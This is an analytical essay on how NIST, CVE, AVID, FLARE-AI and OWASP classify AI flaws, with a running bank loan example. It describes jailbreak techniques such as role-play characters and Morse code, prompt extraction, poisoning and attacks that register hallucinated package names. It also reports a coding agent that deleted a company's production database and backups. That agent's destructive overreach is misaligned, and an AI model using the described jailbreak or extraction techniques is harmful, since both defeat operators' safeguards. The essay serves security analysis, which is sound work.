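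The organisers of the DEF CON exercise moved some way towards this kind of testing in 2024. *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, from the research centre CSET, reports that they asked participants for flaws not mentioned in the model card, which describes what a model is supposed to do. The aim was to get beyond one-off breaks in a model's safeguards. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, also from CSET, notes that even a better exercise can only show that a weakness exists, not that there are none.

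### Two registers: AVID and CVE

Testers can record the flaws they find in the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which is run by a US nonprofit. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf (2023) mention in *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?* that AVID was a partner in the 2023 exercise. Its founders modelled their taxonomy on ATT&CK and ATLAS but designed it to cover more than attacks. One view of the taxonomy groups failures by their effect, under Security, Ethics and Performance. The other, meant for developers, groups them by the stage of development at which they arise.

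Under this scheme, the poisoned loan data would be a security failure and the skewed records an ethical one, and both could go into the same database. AVID's *Database* also distinguishes a report, which captures "one concrete occurrence with supporting evidence", from a vulnerability, which captures a failure that recurs.

Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* describes how AVID changed in 2026. It now covers only general-purpose AI, such as chatbots, agents and the tools for building them, and keeps older records as legacy entries. A model built solely to score loan applicants would no longer qualify, though an agent that runs on a general-purpose model would. The three-part taxonomy is now one of several that users can choose from. The update added 277 reports, some from automated tests of language models and others from lists of ordinary software flaws. AVID has paused adding vulnerabilities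 because the community has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is.

The CVE Program (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives publicly disclosed flaws the identification numbers that security teams around the world use, and it authorises software suppliers and other organisations to assign them. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, with a negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions or behaviour that allow someone to break a stated or implied security policy.

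Another rule advises against counting anything without a security impact. Its examples of such an impact are increased access for an attacker and reduced availability. As under NIST's SP 800-30, the skewed records would not count, and the agent's refusals would count only if the agent broke a security policy. The poisoned model might qualify, since the rules allow a number for a product that someone has modified to make it malicious. But they advise against numbers for products that were never publicly available, so a model the bank built for internal use would probably not get one.

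The chip maker NVIDIA has argued that bias falls outside CVE's definition of a vulnerability. It groups bias with memorised training data and susceptibility to attack as "statistical behaviors of models", which it says developers should handle when they design an application. NVIDIA compares the model to a database that works as intended inside a badly written program. The comparison suits memorised data better than bias. An application can stop strangers from sending queries that extract private data, but a biased loan model harms applicants when it answers the bank's own queries.

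The rules leave some room for change. Assigners may not decide a case solely on whether the product uses AI. They may recognise new kinds of vulnerability after "sociotechnical and other changes", such as a change in attitudes towards sending data unencrypted. If they cannot reach a clear decision, they should assign a number, and if consensus develops around a "vulnerability-like" issue, the programme must consider revising its rules. Someone could use these provisions to argue that bias should count as a vulnerability, but every example in them concerns security. The programme's work on AI has so far also concerned security. Minutes of the CVE Board describe a draft playbook that focuses on prompt injection and on bugs in the way software loads model files.

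### A common report for all flaws

Some researchers prefer to separate reporting from the argument about definitions. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which builds on a 2025 proposal, presents a single form for flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents. Its definition of a flaw closely follows the second half of CVE's definition of a vulnerability. The main difference is that the policy need not be about security and can instead concern safety or "other undesirable effects from use of the AI system". That would include discrimination if the bank had a policy against it, even an implicit one.

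The form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the third is yes, the form gives guidance on the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. A flaw can be reported even if the answer to the second is no, whereas CVE's definition of a vulnerability includes the possibility of exploitation. The researchers define both hazards and vulnerabilities as conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference they note is that safety engineers tend to say "hazard" and security professionals "vulnerability."

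The case for FLARE-AI, a system for reporting AI flaws, is based on a survey of 12 existing reporting systems and advice from 49 experts. The existing systems accept different kinds of problems and collect between 7 and 53 pieces of information. Only three allow anonymous reports. A researcher whose finding affects several companies may have to complete a form for each, and there is little evidence that the companies share the reports they receive. FLARE-AI requires six answers and can send one report to many recipients.

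This would help with problems that nobody currently hears about, but a pattern would still be hard to prove. A reporter who suspects unfair lending would still need hundreds of trials or access to the bank's decisions. Longpre and colleagues also acknowledge that deciding what counts as a flaw involves value judgements. They have yet to measure whether their form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

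Companies, meanwhile, mostly keep harmful output apart from security flaws. The survey compared four channels run by AI developers.

| Channel | What it accepts | How it classifies reports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | By flaw and by attacker's tactic |
| Google, AI vulnerability programme | Vulnerabilities | By flaw |
| OpenAI, through the bounty platform Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | By flaw |
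| OpenAI, content reporting form | Safety incidents | By harm |

Google recognises four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme, and it sends content violations to separate channels. OpenAI also has separate forms, though the two can overlap. The division is not complete, because Anthropic also has a bounty for model safety, whose expansion it announced in August 2024. But someone who found that a chatbot gave one group worse advice about loans would have to work out which form to use. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed.

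## Misuse: harm defined by the owner's restrictions

Since March 2025, AI 100-2, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, has treated misuse as a kind of attack in which somebody deliberately gets around a restriction that the owner has built into an AI system. Unlike a company that accepts reports of harmful output, NIST does not have to decide which outputs are harmful, because the owner chooses the restrictions.

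### How NIST classifies an attack

NIST had been working on such a taxonomy for several years. By December 2020, its cybersecurity centre was reviewing comments on an early draft, according to NCCoE's *artificial intelligence adversarial machine learning*. The first edition of AI 100-2, numbered 2023, came out in January 2024, and the second in March 2025. Both cover attacks that exploit how models learn from data. They leave attacks on the computers that run the models to ordinary security taxonomies.

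In the second edition, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. There are four goals:

- **Availability breakdown** means disrupting other people's access to the system.
- **Integrity violation** means making the system perform badly at its intended task and produce what the attacker wants.
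- **Privacy compromise** means extracting restricted information about the training data or the model. Most security catalogues would call this a breach of confidentiality.
- **Misuse enablement** means getting around the owner's restrictions. It applies only to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

An attacker's capabilities are what the attacker can control, such as the training data, the model's parameters or the source code. Some attackers can only send queries. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing, and gray-box attacks fall between the two. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical, and uses white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case.

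The poisoned version of the loan case fits this scheme quite well.

| Dimension | Poisoned loan records |
|---|---|
| Type of system | Predictive |
| Stage | Training |
| Goal | Integrity violation |
| Capability | Control of some training data, including the label "defaulted" |
| Knowledge | Gray-box, if the outsider has seen the records but not the model |

The closest entry in NIST's index is Targeted Poisoning (NISTAML.024), although NIST describes this as an attack on a few chosen samples, and the outsider targets a whole group. None of NIST's four attacker goals is to make a model unfair. An analyst would therefore record the attack as an integrity violation, as they would if the false records had made the model misjudge applicants at random.

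The skewed records do not fit the five dimensions, because three of them describe an attacker and this case has none. Both NIST editions also explicitly exclude such cases. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) rules out unintentional factors such as design flaws and "data or algorithm biases", even if an adversary might exploit them. The 2025 edition rules out flaws that cause failures "outside the context of adversarial use, such as inaccuracy", and this passage no longer mentions bias.

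The 2025 wording seems to leave more room for biases that attackers can exploit, such as the one in the BSI's face recognition example. It excludes that bias only when nobody is exploiting it, whereas the 2024 wording always excludes it. Neither edition covers a biased model that harms people in ordinary use.

### From abuse to misuse enablement

The 2024 edition called the fourth goal abuse, meaning that an attacker "repurposes a GenAI system's intended use to achieve their own objectives". NIST's examples included promoting hate speech or discrimination, inciting violence against specific groups, and producing malicious code. The edition therefore covered discrimination that an attacker might use AI to promote but excluded biases that arose by accident.

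In 2025, NIST replaced "abuse" with "misuse enablement," in which the attacker aims to "deliberately circumvent technical restrictions" that the system's owner has placed on its use. Restrictions against harmful output are only one example.

| | January 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the goal | Abuse | Misuse enablement |
| What the attacker departs from | The system's intended use | The owner's technical restrictions |
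| Examples | Hate speech, discrimination, incitement, cyberattacks | Getting past restrictions on output that could harm others |
| Purpose of a jailbreak | To produce content such as misinformation, sexual content or malware | To get around restrictions on the model's output |

The 2024 edition listed specific content, but it had already begun to rely on the owner's rules, since it noted that model creators often set safeguards against that content. The 2025 definition is based on the owner's restrictions instead of a list, so it would not need to change if every owner forbade something different.

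The change may partly reflect who wrote the second edition. People from NIST, Northeastern University and the security company Robust Intelligence wrote the first. For the second, NIST added Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute and Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute. Both institutes study how well developers' safeguards work, so an entry for breaking safeguards would have been useful to them.

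### The 2026 draft

NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on 9 November, with comments due by 18 December. The draft, renumbered SP 2400-102, focuses on agents. The 2025 edition covered agents in a section of less than a page and warned briefly elsewhere that hostile text in a document or web page could hijack them. The draft adds a separate index of attacks on agents, but NIST still arranges the taxonomy by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

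An index is useful because other documents can cite its entries. Apostol Vassilev, the taxonomy's first author, said in a presentation that the 2025 index lets people refer precisely to attacks and helps companies build products that check compliance. With an index for agents, a bank could require its supplier to test for particular attacks on its lending agent. Somebody who planted instructions on a web page to make the agent refuse certain postcodes would be an attacker in NIST's sense, but there would still be no attacker to classify if the agent started using postcodes as a shortcut by itself.

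The draft also refers to SI, or "super intelligence", where earlier editions referred to AI. On 29 September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to make this change, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. The word usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, points out, and some agencies still say AI. But NIST did not limit the draft to such systems. Its announcement repeats whole sentences from the 2025 abstract with "SI" in place of "AI". The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*

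### How a jailbreak becomes a security violation

The 2025 definition turns a question about harmful content into one about broken restrictions. This happens in several steps:

1. A developer trains a language model on a large amount of internet text. The model gains abilities that the developer wants and others that it does not want, such as writing convincing phishing emails.
2. The developer trains the model further to curb unwanted answers. People write examples of good answers and compare the model's attempts, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts the first model to score well. A company that deploys the model can add a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions.
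3. NIST classes both the safety training and the system prompt as technical restrictions.
4. A user finds a prompt that gets past them. This is a jailbreak, which NIST defines by its aim of circumventing restrictions on output.
5. The jailbreak counts as misuse enablement, alongside attacks on availability, integrity and privacy. An analyst can classify it without judging the answer that the user obtained.

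NIST classifies the techniques "without specificity as to the particular kinds of misuse" because the same techniques work for many kinds. Some jailbreaks set a model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse, for example by asking it to play a character who never says no. Others put a request in a form that the model understands but its safety training did not cover, such as Morse code or a less common language. A user can use either approach to request malware or racist propaganda.

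Somebody still has to decide what is harmful. Developers need to know what to train against, and NIST's suggested defences include filters that detect "harmful or undesirable" text. Automated red teaming, in which one model attacks another, also needs a judge to decide whether an attack succeeded. A bank and a charity could use the same attack, with the same NIST identifier, but give their judges different instructions.

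Safety training is also less precise than most security rules. If only loan officers may read salaries, anyone can tell whether a clerk has broken the rule. Safety training only makes some answers less likely, so a model may refuse a request in one wording and grant it in another. If it gives a harmful answer to a plain question, the answer is not misuse enablement, because the user has not deliberately circumvented anything. The index has a separate entry for "Misaligned Outputs" under integrity violations. A user who gets the same harmful answer by disguising the request is an attacker.

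It can also be unclear who the owner is. Some developers publish their models' parameters so that others can modify them, and a company that downloads such a model can retrain it to stop refusing requests. NIST calls this "fine-tuning circumvention" and lists it among the attacks available to someone who controls a model. But the company runs its own copy and might reasonably consider itself the owner. The definition does not settle whether the original developer's restriction still binds the company.

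### Three cases

Suppose the bank in the loan case also runs a language-model assistant that answers applicants' questions and drafts letters for loan officers.

A bank has instructed its AI assistant never to discourage people from applying because of their ethnic group. A loan officer gets it to write such a letter by saying it is for a novel, then sends the letter to real applicants. Under NIST's scheme, this is misuse enablement, so the bank's security team has a reason to act on the discrimination. The team would have the same reason if the officer had tricked the assistant into recommending a rival's mortgage and the bank had forbidden that too, because the definition does not distinguish rules that protect applicants from rules that protect profits.

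If the bank never restricted such letters, the officer can ask for one directly. The applicants receive the same letter, but this is not misuse enablement because the officer has not circumvented a restriction. The 2024 definition of abuse might have covered this request, since the bank presumably did not intend the assistant to promote discrimination.

The definition works even less well when the bank itself wants the harm. If the bank instructs the assistant to quote only its most expensive loans to people from certain postcodes, and the assistant obeys, the bank is not an attacker under either edition. But an applicant who persuades the assistant to ignore the instruction and quote the standard rate is arguably an attacker, because she has deliberately got around a restriction in the system prompt.

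A researcher suspects that the bank's assistant would treat groups differently if its safety training did not hide the tendency. She uses a jailbreak to test this and publishes the result. The definition requires deliberate circumvention but not malice or damage, so she is an attacker despite her good purpose, unless the bank has agreed to the test. With the bank's agreement, the same prompts are red teaming, which NIST recommends along with bug bounties.

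| Case | Abuse (2024) | Misuse enablement (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| The officer tricks the assistant into writing a forbidden letter | Yes | Yes |
| The officer asks for the letter and no restriction exists | Arguably | No |
| The bank tells the assistant to steer some postcodes to costly loans | No | No |
| The researcher jailbreaks the assistant without permission | Arguable | Yes |
| The researcher does so with permission | No | No |

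Computer security already treats permission this way. A tester who breaks into a network under contract does the same things as an intruder, but with the owner's permission. The rule works well when the owner is the likely victim, because a company has good reason to let someone find weaknesses in its defences. When the likely victims are applicants, the bank may prefer that nobody look, so the rule works less well.

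### Who counts as an attacker

Critics had objected to the field's use of the word "attacker" before NIST published either edition. Kendra Albert, Jonathon Penney, Bruce Schneier and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, the lead author of Microsoft's 2019 failure list, argued in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) that attacks and defences have political effects. They argued that people can use attacks for socially desirable ends, and that those who run AI systems can use defences to suppress dissent or stop outsiders from investigating the systems.

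Under NIST's categories, a protester who wears patterned glasses to confuse a face recognition camera is committing an integrity violation, even if the government uses the camera to identify its critics. Somebody who queries a model to find out whether a company trained it on her medical records is carrying out membership inference, which NIST lists as a privacy compromise, although she is trying to protect her own privacy.

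The objection also applies to the bank. An applicant who suspects that the assistant has secret instructions about postcodes could try to extract its system prompt. For certain models, researchers recovered more than 60% of such prompts with a few fixed requests, such as asking the model to repeat every sentence in the conversation. NIST calls this prompt extraction, classes it as another privacy compromise, and notes that companies may consider their prompts commercial secrets. To protect its loan model from theft, the bank might also limit the number of queries or block suspicious ones, both defences that NIST mentions. A tester who needs 938 applications to detect a five-point gap between groups would probably run into both.

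Misuse enablement makes the objection stronger because NIST defines it only by what the owner has restricted. NIST's other goals refer to properties that can matter to many people, such as the privacy of those whose records are in the training data. Many restrictions set by owners protect others, for instance by making it harder to produce malware, but the definition does not require them to.

One argument for defining misuse by the owner's restrictions is that a shared standard has to be neutral about content. Developers in different countries and industries forbid different things, and people disagree about many harms, including hate speech. If NIST had tried to list every harmful output, it would have had to defend the list and revise it often, and companies that disagreed might have ignored the whole taxonomy. An entry for a technique means the same thing to all of them, so they can compare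 attacks and defences without first agreeing on politics, which suits NIST's aim of establishing a common language. "Attacker" can also describe a technical role without implying wrongdoing, because an engineer testing a safeguard needs to know what the person trying to get past it can do, but not whether that person has a good cause.

This is a good argument for leaving out a list of harmful content. It is a less convincing defence of the whole definition, because the scheme treats all owners' rules alike but favours owners over everyone else. The word "attacker" also does not always keep its purely technical meaning. NIST states that the taxonomy is voluntary and has no legal force, but it also wants the taxonomy to inform other standards, and Vassilev expects companies to build compliance products on it. A product that reports every jailbreak under one identifier would put the researcher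 in the same category as the officer who wrote the discriminatory letter.

NIST could reduce this problem without judging any content. An entry could record the technique along with whether the person had permission, what they were trying to do, and whom the restriction protected. Anyone deciding whether to ban a user or call a lawyer would then have these details, and the engineer could ignore them.

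## Misinformation and overreliance: model errors on OWASP's list

Misuse, in NIST's sense, requires someone to get around a restriction on purpose. OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of risks in software built on large language models (LLMs), includes a risk that doesn't require this, in which a model gives a false answer to an ordinary question and a person or program relies on it. OWASP listed this risk as Overreliance in 2023 and as Misinformation in the 2025 edition. In August 2026, Misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh, after OWASP compared practitioners' votes with records of actual incidents for the first time.

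### The ten risks

Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the risks in the first edition were purely theoretical. By the time OWASP (2026) published the third edition on 3 August, companies were using language models widely enough that some of those risks had occurred in practice. Readers downloaded the new edition more than 10,000 times in 48 hours, according to an OWASP press release (2026).

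| 2026 | Risk | What can go wrong | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | Input makes the model behave in ways the developer did not intend | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | The application reveals confidential data | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply Chain | Models, data or software from other suppliers bring in weaknesses | 3 |
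| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | Somebody corrupts the data or the model | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | Uncontrolled use disrupts the service or runs up its costs | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | The model gives false or misleading information that seems credible | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | Outsiders discover instructions meant only for the model | 7, as System Prompt Leakage |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws affect the search system that supplies the model with documents | 8 |
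| 10 | Improper Output Handling | Other software uses the model's output without making it safe first | 5 |

Other entries on OWASP's list besides misinformation can also occur without an attacker. OWASP's definition of prompt injection covers input from legitimate users as well as malicious ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. An agent stuck in a loop can exhaust a company's budget as thoroughly as an attacker could. But these failures give somebody control or data they should not have, or use up resources. A false answer can misinform a customer even when the data remains secret, the permissions intact and the service available.

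### From the user's trust to the model's answer

In 2023, OWASP defined overreliance (*LLM09*) largely by how people and systems respond to model errors. According to the entry, overreliance can occur when a model "produces erroneous information and provides it in an authoritative manner". The damage follows when people or systems trust that information "without oversight or confirmation".

OWASP tied false output more closely to security between versions 1.0 and 1.1 of this first edition. In version 1.0, it listed the consequences of false output as misinformation, miscommunication, legal issues and reputational damage. It added "a security breach" to the front of that list in version 1.1. One example in version 1.0 described only a model giving inaccurate information. In the corresponding example in version 1.1, OWASP added that the surrounding system lacked suitable checks and that the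 answer misled the user in a harmful way. In both versions, OWASP warned that code written by a model could contain vulnerabilities that nobody noticed.

The 2025 edition of OWASP's list shifted the fault to the model's output. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* defines the problem as "false or misleading information that appears credible" and calls it "a core vulnerability" for applications that rely on language models. One major cause is hallucination, in which a model fills gaps in its training data with statistically plausible inventions. Biases from the training data are another. The examples in OWASP's *LLM09:2025 誤情報 (Misinformation)*, a Japanese translation, include Air Canada losing a legal case after its chatbot misinformed travellers, and ChatGPT making up court cases.

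According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a commentary by the security company Invicti, the renamed 2025 entry is still mostly about people who trust fluent answers too much. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the 2026 definition is broader, covering incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading information that is credible enough to influence "a human decision, automated workflow or an agent action".

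| Edition | Name | Where the fault mainly lies | Does it need an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Overreliance | In people or systems that trust the model without checking | No |
| 2025 | Misinformation | In the false output | No |
| 2026 | Misinformation | In the workflow that turns false output into a decision or action | No |

Suppose the bank's assistant wrongly tells a creditworthy applicant that her income is too low, so she never applies. Under the 2023 entry, the failure is that she believed the answer and the bank had nothing in place to catch it. Under the 2025 entry, the false answer is itself the failure. The 2026 definition covers the case because the answer influenced her decision, and it would also cover an agent that read the same answer and closed her file. Where OWASP places the fault affects the remedy it recommends. Its 2023 advice included disclaimers about risk,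 which put some of the burden on the reader and don't help when an agent acts on the answer. Its 2026 recommendations included grounding answers in authoritative, current sources and verifying claims before acting on them.

These definitions include bias only as a cause of false information. If the assistant had learned from the skewed loan records and told an officer that people from one group rarely repay, that statement would be misinformation. The entry doesn't cover the agent that refuses whole postcodes, because that agent acts on a true statistic. If an assistant gave one group false answers twice as often as another, the entry would cover each false answer but not the difference between the groups.

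### Whether errors belong on a security list

The security specialist rharang contributed to the 2023 list but not to its successor. In *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release* (2025), he called Misinformation "not really strictly a security issue". He did not object to the entry's content and thought developers should educate their users about false output, but he did not think this advice belonged on a list of security risks.

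The rest of the list partly supports his objection. If a program runs a model's faulty code without checking it, the failure can be classified as Improper Output Handling. If an agent acts on false information using permissions it never needed, Excessive Agency covers it. Much of what remains involves people who believed something untrue, like the travellers who asked Air Canada's chatbot for help, and a consumer lawyer might know more about that problem than a security engineer.

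Security companies have also had less to offer against misinformation. A filter can recognise a credit card number by its format, but a false interest rate has the same format as a true one. In *Stay Ahead of AI Threats*, Trend Micro, a sponsor of the OWASP project, matched its products to nine of the ten risks in the 2025 edition. The exception was misinformation, and the company's tools to check output for accuracy, bias and potential harm were still planned.

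There is a practical argument for keeping misinformation on OWASP's list, because the list's readers decide what a model's output can reach and can require a check before an answer changes a record or goes to a customer. A wrong answer is also easier to specify than an unfair one. A bank can compare a quoted rate with its price list, but it has no document that establishes which measure of fairness to use. On balance the entry seems useful to developers, though the word "vulnerability" fits only when something can exploit or trigger the error and cause damage. An ordinary question can trigger an error, but most false answers are no use to an attacker.

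In 2026, practitioners ranked Misinformation near the bottom in the vote. This is consistent with rharang's doubts, although someone can rank a risk low and still want it on the list.

### Votes and incidents in 2026

OWASP based the earlier editions on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, Wilson told ReversingLabs. It then built classifiers, programs that assign each record to a category. About 86% of the records (6,639) had enough detail to be sorted.

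The votes kept three quarters of the weight and the incidents received one quarter. The project leaders chose this split because they saw the list as a consensus product and did not want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They thought a quarter was enough to move an entry when votes and incidents differed widely.

The rankings by vote and by incidents differed most on Misinformation, which was near the top by incidents but lower in the vote. Prompt Injection came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone.

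This example uses invented scores from 0 to 100 to show how the weighting works. The combined score is 0.75 times the vote score plus 0.25 times the incident score. Categories X and Y stand for two other entries near the bottom of the list.

| Category | Vote | Incidents | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 100 | 5 | 76.25 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Misinformation | 30 | 90 | 45 |
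| Category X | 45 | 25 | 40 |
| Category Y | 40 | 30 | 37.5 |

Misinformation would rank behind X and Y on votes alone, but counting incidents moves it above both. Because votes have three times the weight of incidents, a category can overtake another only if its lead in incidents is more than three times its deficit in votes. Misinformation trails X by 15 points in the vote, so it needs a lead of more than 45 points in incidents, and it has 65. The order also depends on the choice of weights. With equal weights, Misinformation would score 60 and finish above Prompt Injection, which would fall to 52.5.

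It also depends on what OWASP weighted. Invicti reports that votes and incidents fully agreed on Sensitive Information Disclosure. If that means it ranked second in both, its weighted average position would be 2. Prompt Injection ranked first in the vote and eleventh at best in the incidents, so it would average at least 3.5 and lose first place. It kept first place, so OWASP probably did not simply average positions. Either the size of its lead in the vote counted, as in the example, or the project leaders adjusted for how incidents come to light.

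### What the incident counts measure

OWASP says the count of prompt injections is low because "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti concludes that low counts "mean the defenses are working". This may be partly true, but the count could also be low because attacks are rare, hard to notice or seldom reported. Wilson himself said that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Defences elsewhere in the system could still stop those attacks, but one cannot tell from the count alone. Better evidence would be the share of attempted injections that succeed, or a comparison between well-defended and poorly defended systems.

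The categories also differ in kind, since prompt injection is a way of causing damage and disclosure of sensitive information is the damage itself. If an attacker planted an instruction in a loan application that made the bank's assistant reveal other customers' salaries, the incident would fit both categories. A classifier that chose a single category based on the outcome would label it Sensitive Information Disclosure rather than Prompt Injection.

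The misinformation category is broad enough that the same ambiguity can inflate its count. "Incorrect, incomplete, unsupported, or misleading" could describe almost any bad answer, including one that leads an agent to delete the wrong file. A fake news report written at a user's request is also false information that appears credible, although the model made no error. A database of AI harms may well contain such cases, so a high count of misinformation doesn't necessarily mean there were many accidents.

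Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, another company's commentary, reads the gap as evidence that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. The count does not support a claim this strong. It measures how often something appears in the records, so an invented court case that wastes an afternoon can count as much as one that decides a lawsuit. It also cannot show that no attacker was involved unless somebody separated honest errors from deliberate deception.

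Pooling the databases is also difficult because a vulnerability database records flaws in products, while a harm database records events. One flaw may affect a million users and still be one record. If the vulnerability databases follow rules like CVE's, which require a flaw that someone can exploit, they will contain few false answers to ordinary questions. Most cases of misinformation would then come from the harm database, and misinformation's share of the pooled records would depend on how many records each database contributed.

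Suppose misinformation accounts for 1% of the records in the vulnerability databases and 60% of those in the harm database. A pool of 900 vulnerability records and 100 harm records contains 69 cases of misinformation, or about 7%. A pool with 500 of each contains 305, or about 31%, only because more of its records come from the harm database.

Errors by the classifiers could matter as much. If 300 of the 6,639 records really concerned misinformation, and a classifier found all of them but also mislabelled 5% of the rest, it would add about 317 false cases and more than double the count. Researchers usually check for such errors by having people label a random sample by hand and measuring how often they disagree with the classifier. The 1,075 records that lacked enough detail could also skew the counts, since short reports may be more common for some kinds of failure than for others.

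Public records probably overrepresent failures that embarrass someone in front of an opponent. When a court filing cites invented cases, opposing lawyers will look them up, and the result is public. A company that suffers an injection attack may prefer to repair the damage quietly. False answers can also go unreported, since an applicant who believes what a bank's assistant tells her about her income may never learn that it was wrong.

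Advait Patel, who created a security tool for OWASP, offered ReversingLabs a more modest explanation of the gap, saying that votes reflect what practitioners worry about while incidents reflect what has caused harm. That still gives OWASP a good reason to move Misinformation up, because people who focus on attackers may well overlook errors. Invicti describes how such an error could spread, with a developer's assistant reporting a serious flaw that does not exist and an engineer spending three hours looking for it. But the records are so uneven that a quarter seems a reasonable weight, and the exact rank of any entry should not count for much.

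### How attackers use invented names

Some errors do become security problems in the traditional sense. Models that write code sometimes recommend a software package that does not exist, one of the forms of misinformation in OWASP's 2025 entry. MITRE's ATLAS lists the corresponding attack as Publish Hallucinated Entities. At the bank, it could work like this:

1. A developer asks a coding assistant for a package that checks postcodes. The model invents a plausible name. The installation fails, and the developer loses a few minutes.
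2. An attacker asks models similar questions, notes which invented names keep coming back, and looks for one that nobody has registered.
3. The attacker publishes a malicious package under that name.
4. Another developer, or an agent with permission to install software, receives the same recommendation. This time the installation succeeds, and the attacker's code runs inside the bank.

The model makes the same mistake in the first step and the last. At first the mistake is a nuisance and no attacker is involved, but by the end an attacker has used it to get in. The attacker never touched the model, its training data or the developer's question, so a security team that looked only for tampering with the model would find nothing wrong with it.

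This attack needs a recurring error, because an attacker cannot exploit a name that the model produces only once. The error must also involve something an outsider can claim. If the assistant regularly gave an invented web address for the bank's complaints office, an attacker could register the address and collect applicants' details. A wrong interest rate would give an attacker nothing to register. The attack is therefore a good reason to treat some hallucinations as vulnerabilities, but not every error that OWASP's entry covers.

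A model's error can also help an attacker who doesn't know about it. In the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence overreliance*, a user asks a model about a suspicious email and the model replies that it looks safe. The centre puts this example under the heading "How attacks work", although the model's answer is a failed defence against the attack rather than part of it.

Common checks against false output do not always stop the attack on package names. In 2023, OWASP suggested comparing several answers from a model and discarding inconsistent ones. That helps with random errors, but a false name that recurs often enough to attract an attacker may also pass this test. Mend.io also warns against checking output with a model from the same family, because both models miss the same errors. LLM Armor's *LLM09*, a vendor's guide, advises developers to confirm that a recommended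 package exists on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, and to look for known vulnerabilities. The first check exposes the error only until the attacker registers the name. After that, the package exists and, because it is new, is unlikely to have known vulnerabilities, so it can pass both checks. The bank would be safer if it let developers and agents install only packages approved by its own staff, since an attacker cannot add a package to that list by registering a name.

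## Misalignment: the AI system itself as the source of the threat

If a model invents the name of a software package, a person still has to install it, but an AI agent can act on its own mistakes without anyone's involvement. An agent can also do damage by following its instructions too literally. AI safety researchers call this a form of misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. OWASP put misaligned agents on a list of threats in February 2025, and NIST asked for advice about them in January 2026. Neither assumed an attacker, but NIST asked only about behaviour that endangers confidentiality, integrity or availability.

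### From excessive permissions to misaligned behaviour

OWASP's list for language models had approached the problem through permissions. Its entry on Excessive Agency covers the risk of giving a model more power than it needs. The entry applies whether a planted instruction, a hallucination or an unclear request caused the model to act wrongly, because the damage depends on what the model can do. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by limiting what the model can do, without knowing anything about its objectives.

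On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS in nine seconds, along with the backups on the same storage volumes. Freedom of the Press Foundation reports that one three-month-old backup survived. Giskard (2026), a company that tests AI systems, classifies the incident as Excessive Agency, partly because the agent's credentials gave it far more power than it needed. But the agent also made a terrible choice when it tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting the data it could not access. Tighter permissions would have limited the damage, but they would not have improved that choice.

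OWASP's guide to threats against agents comes closer to describing the choice itself. The first version appeared in February 2025 with 15 threats, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. securedgenai's *Agent Security* lists the seventh as "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors". The sixth, "Intent Breaking & Goal Manipulation", covers the redirection of an agent's objective. Since OWASP gave manipulation its own entry, it presumably meant the seventh to include agents that nobody had manipulated.

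Misalignment fits awkwardly with the guide's method, because the updated version, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), describes threat modeling as analysing a system "from an adversarial perspective". The method can still reveal some dangers that need no adversary. The guide warns that agents can combine tools in unexpected ways and so get around security controls, for instance by fetching sensitive data from one service and including it in an answer that a user can see. An analyst looking for ways to steal the data may discover this path, and blocking it would also stop an agent that took it by accident.

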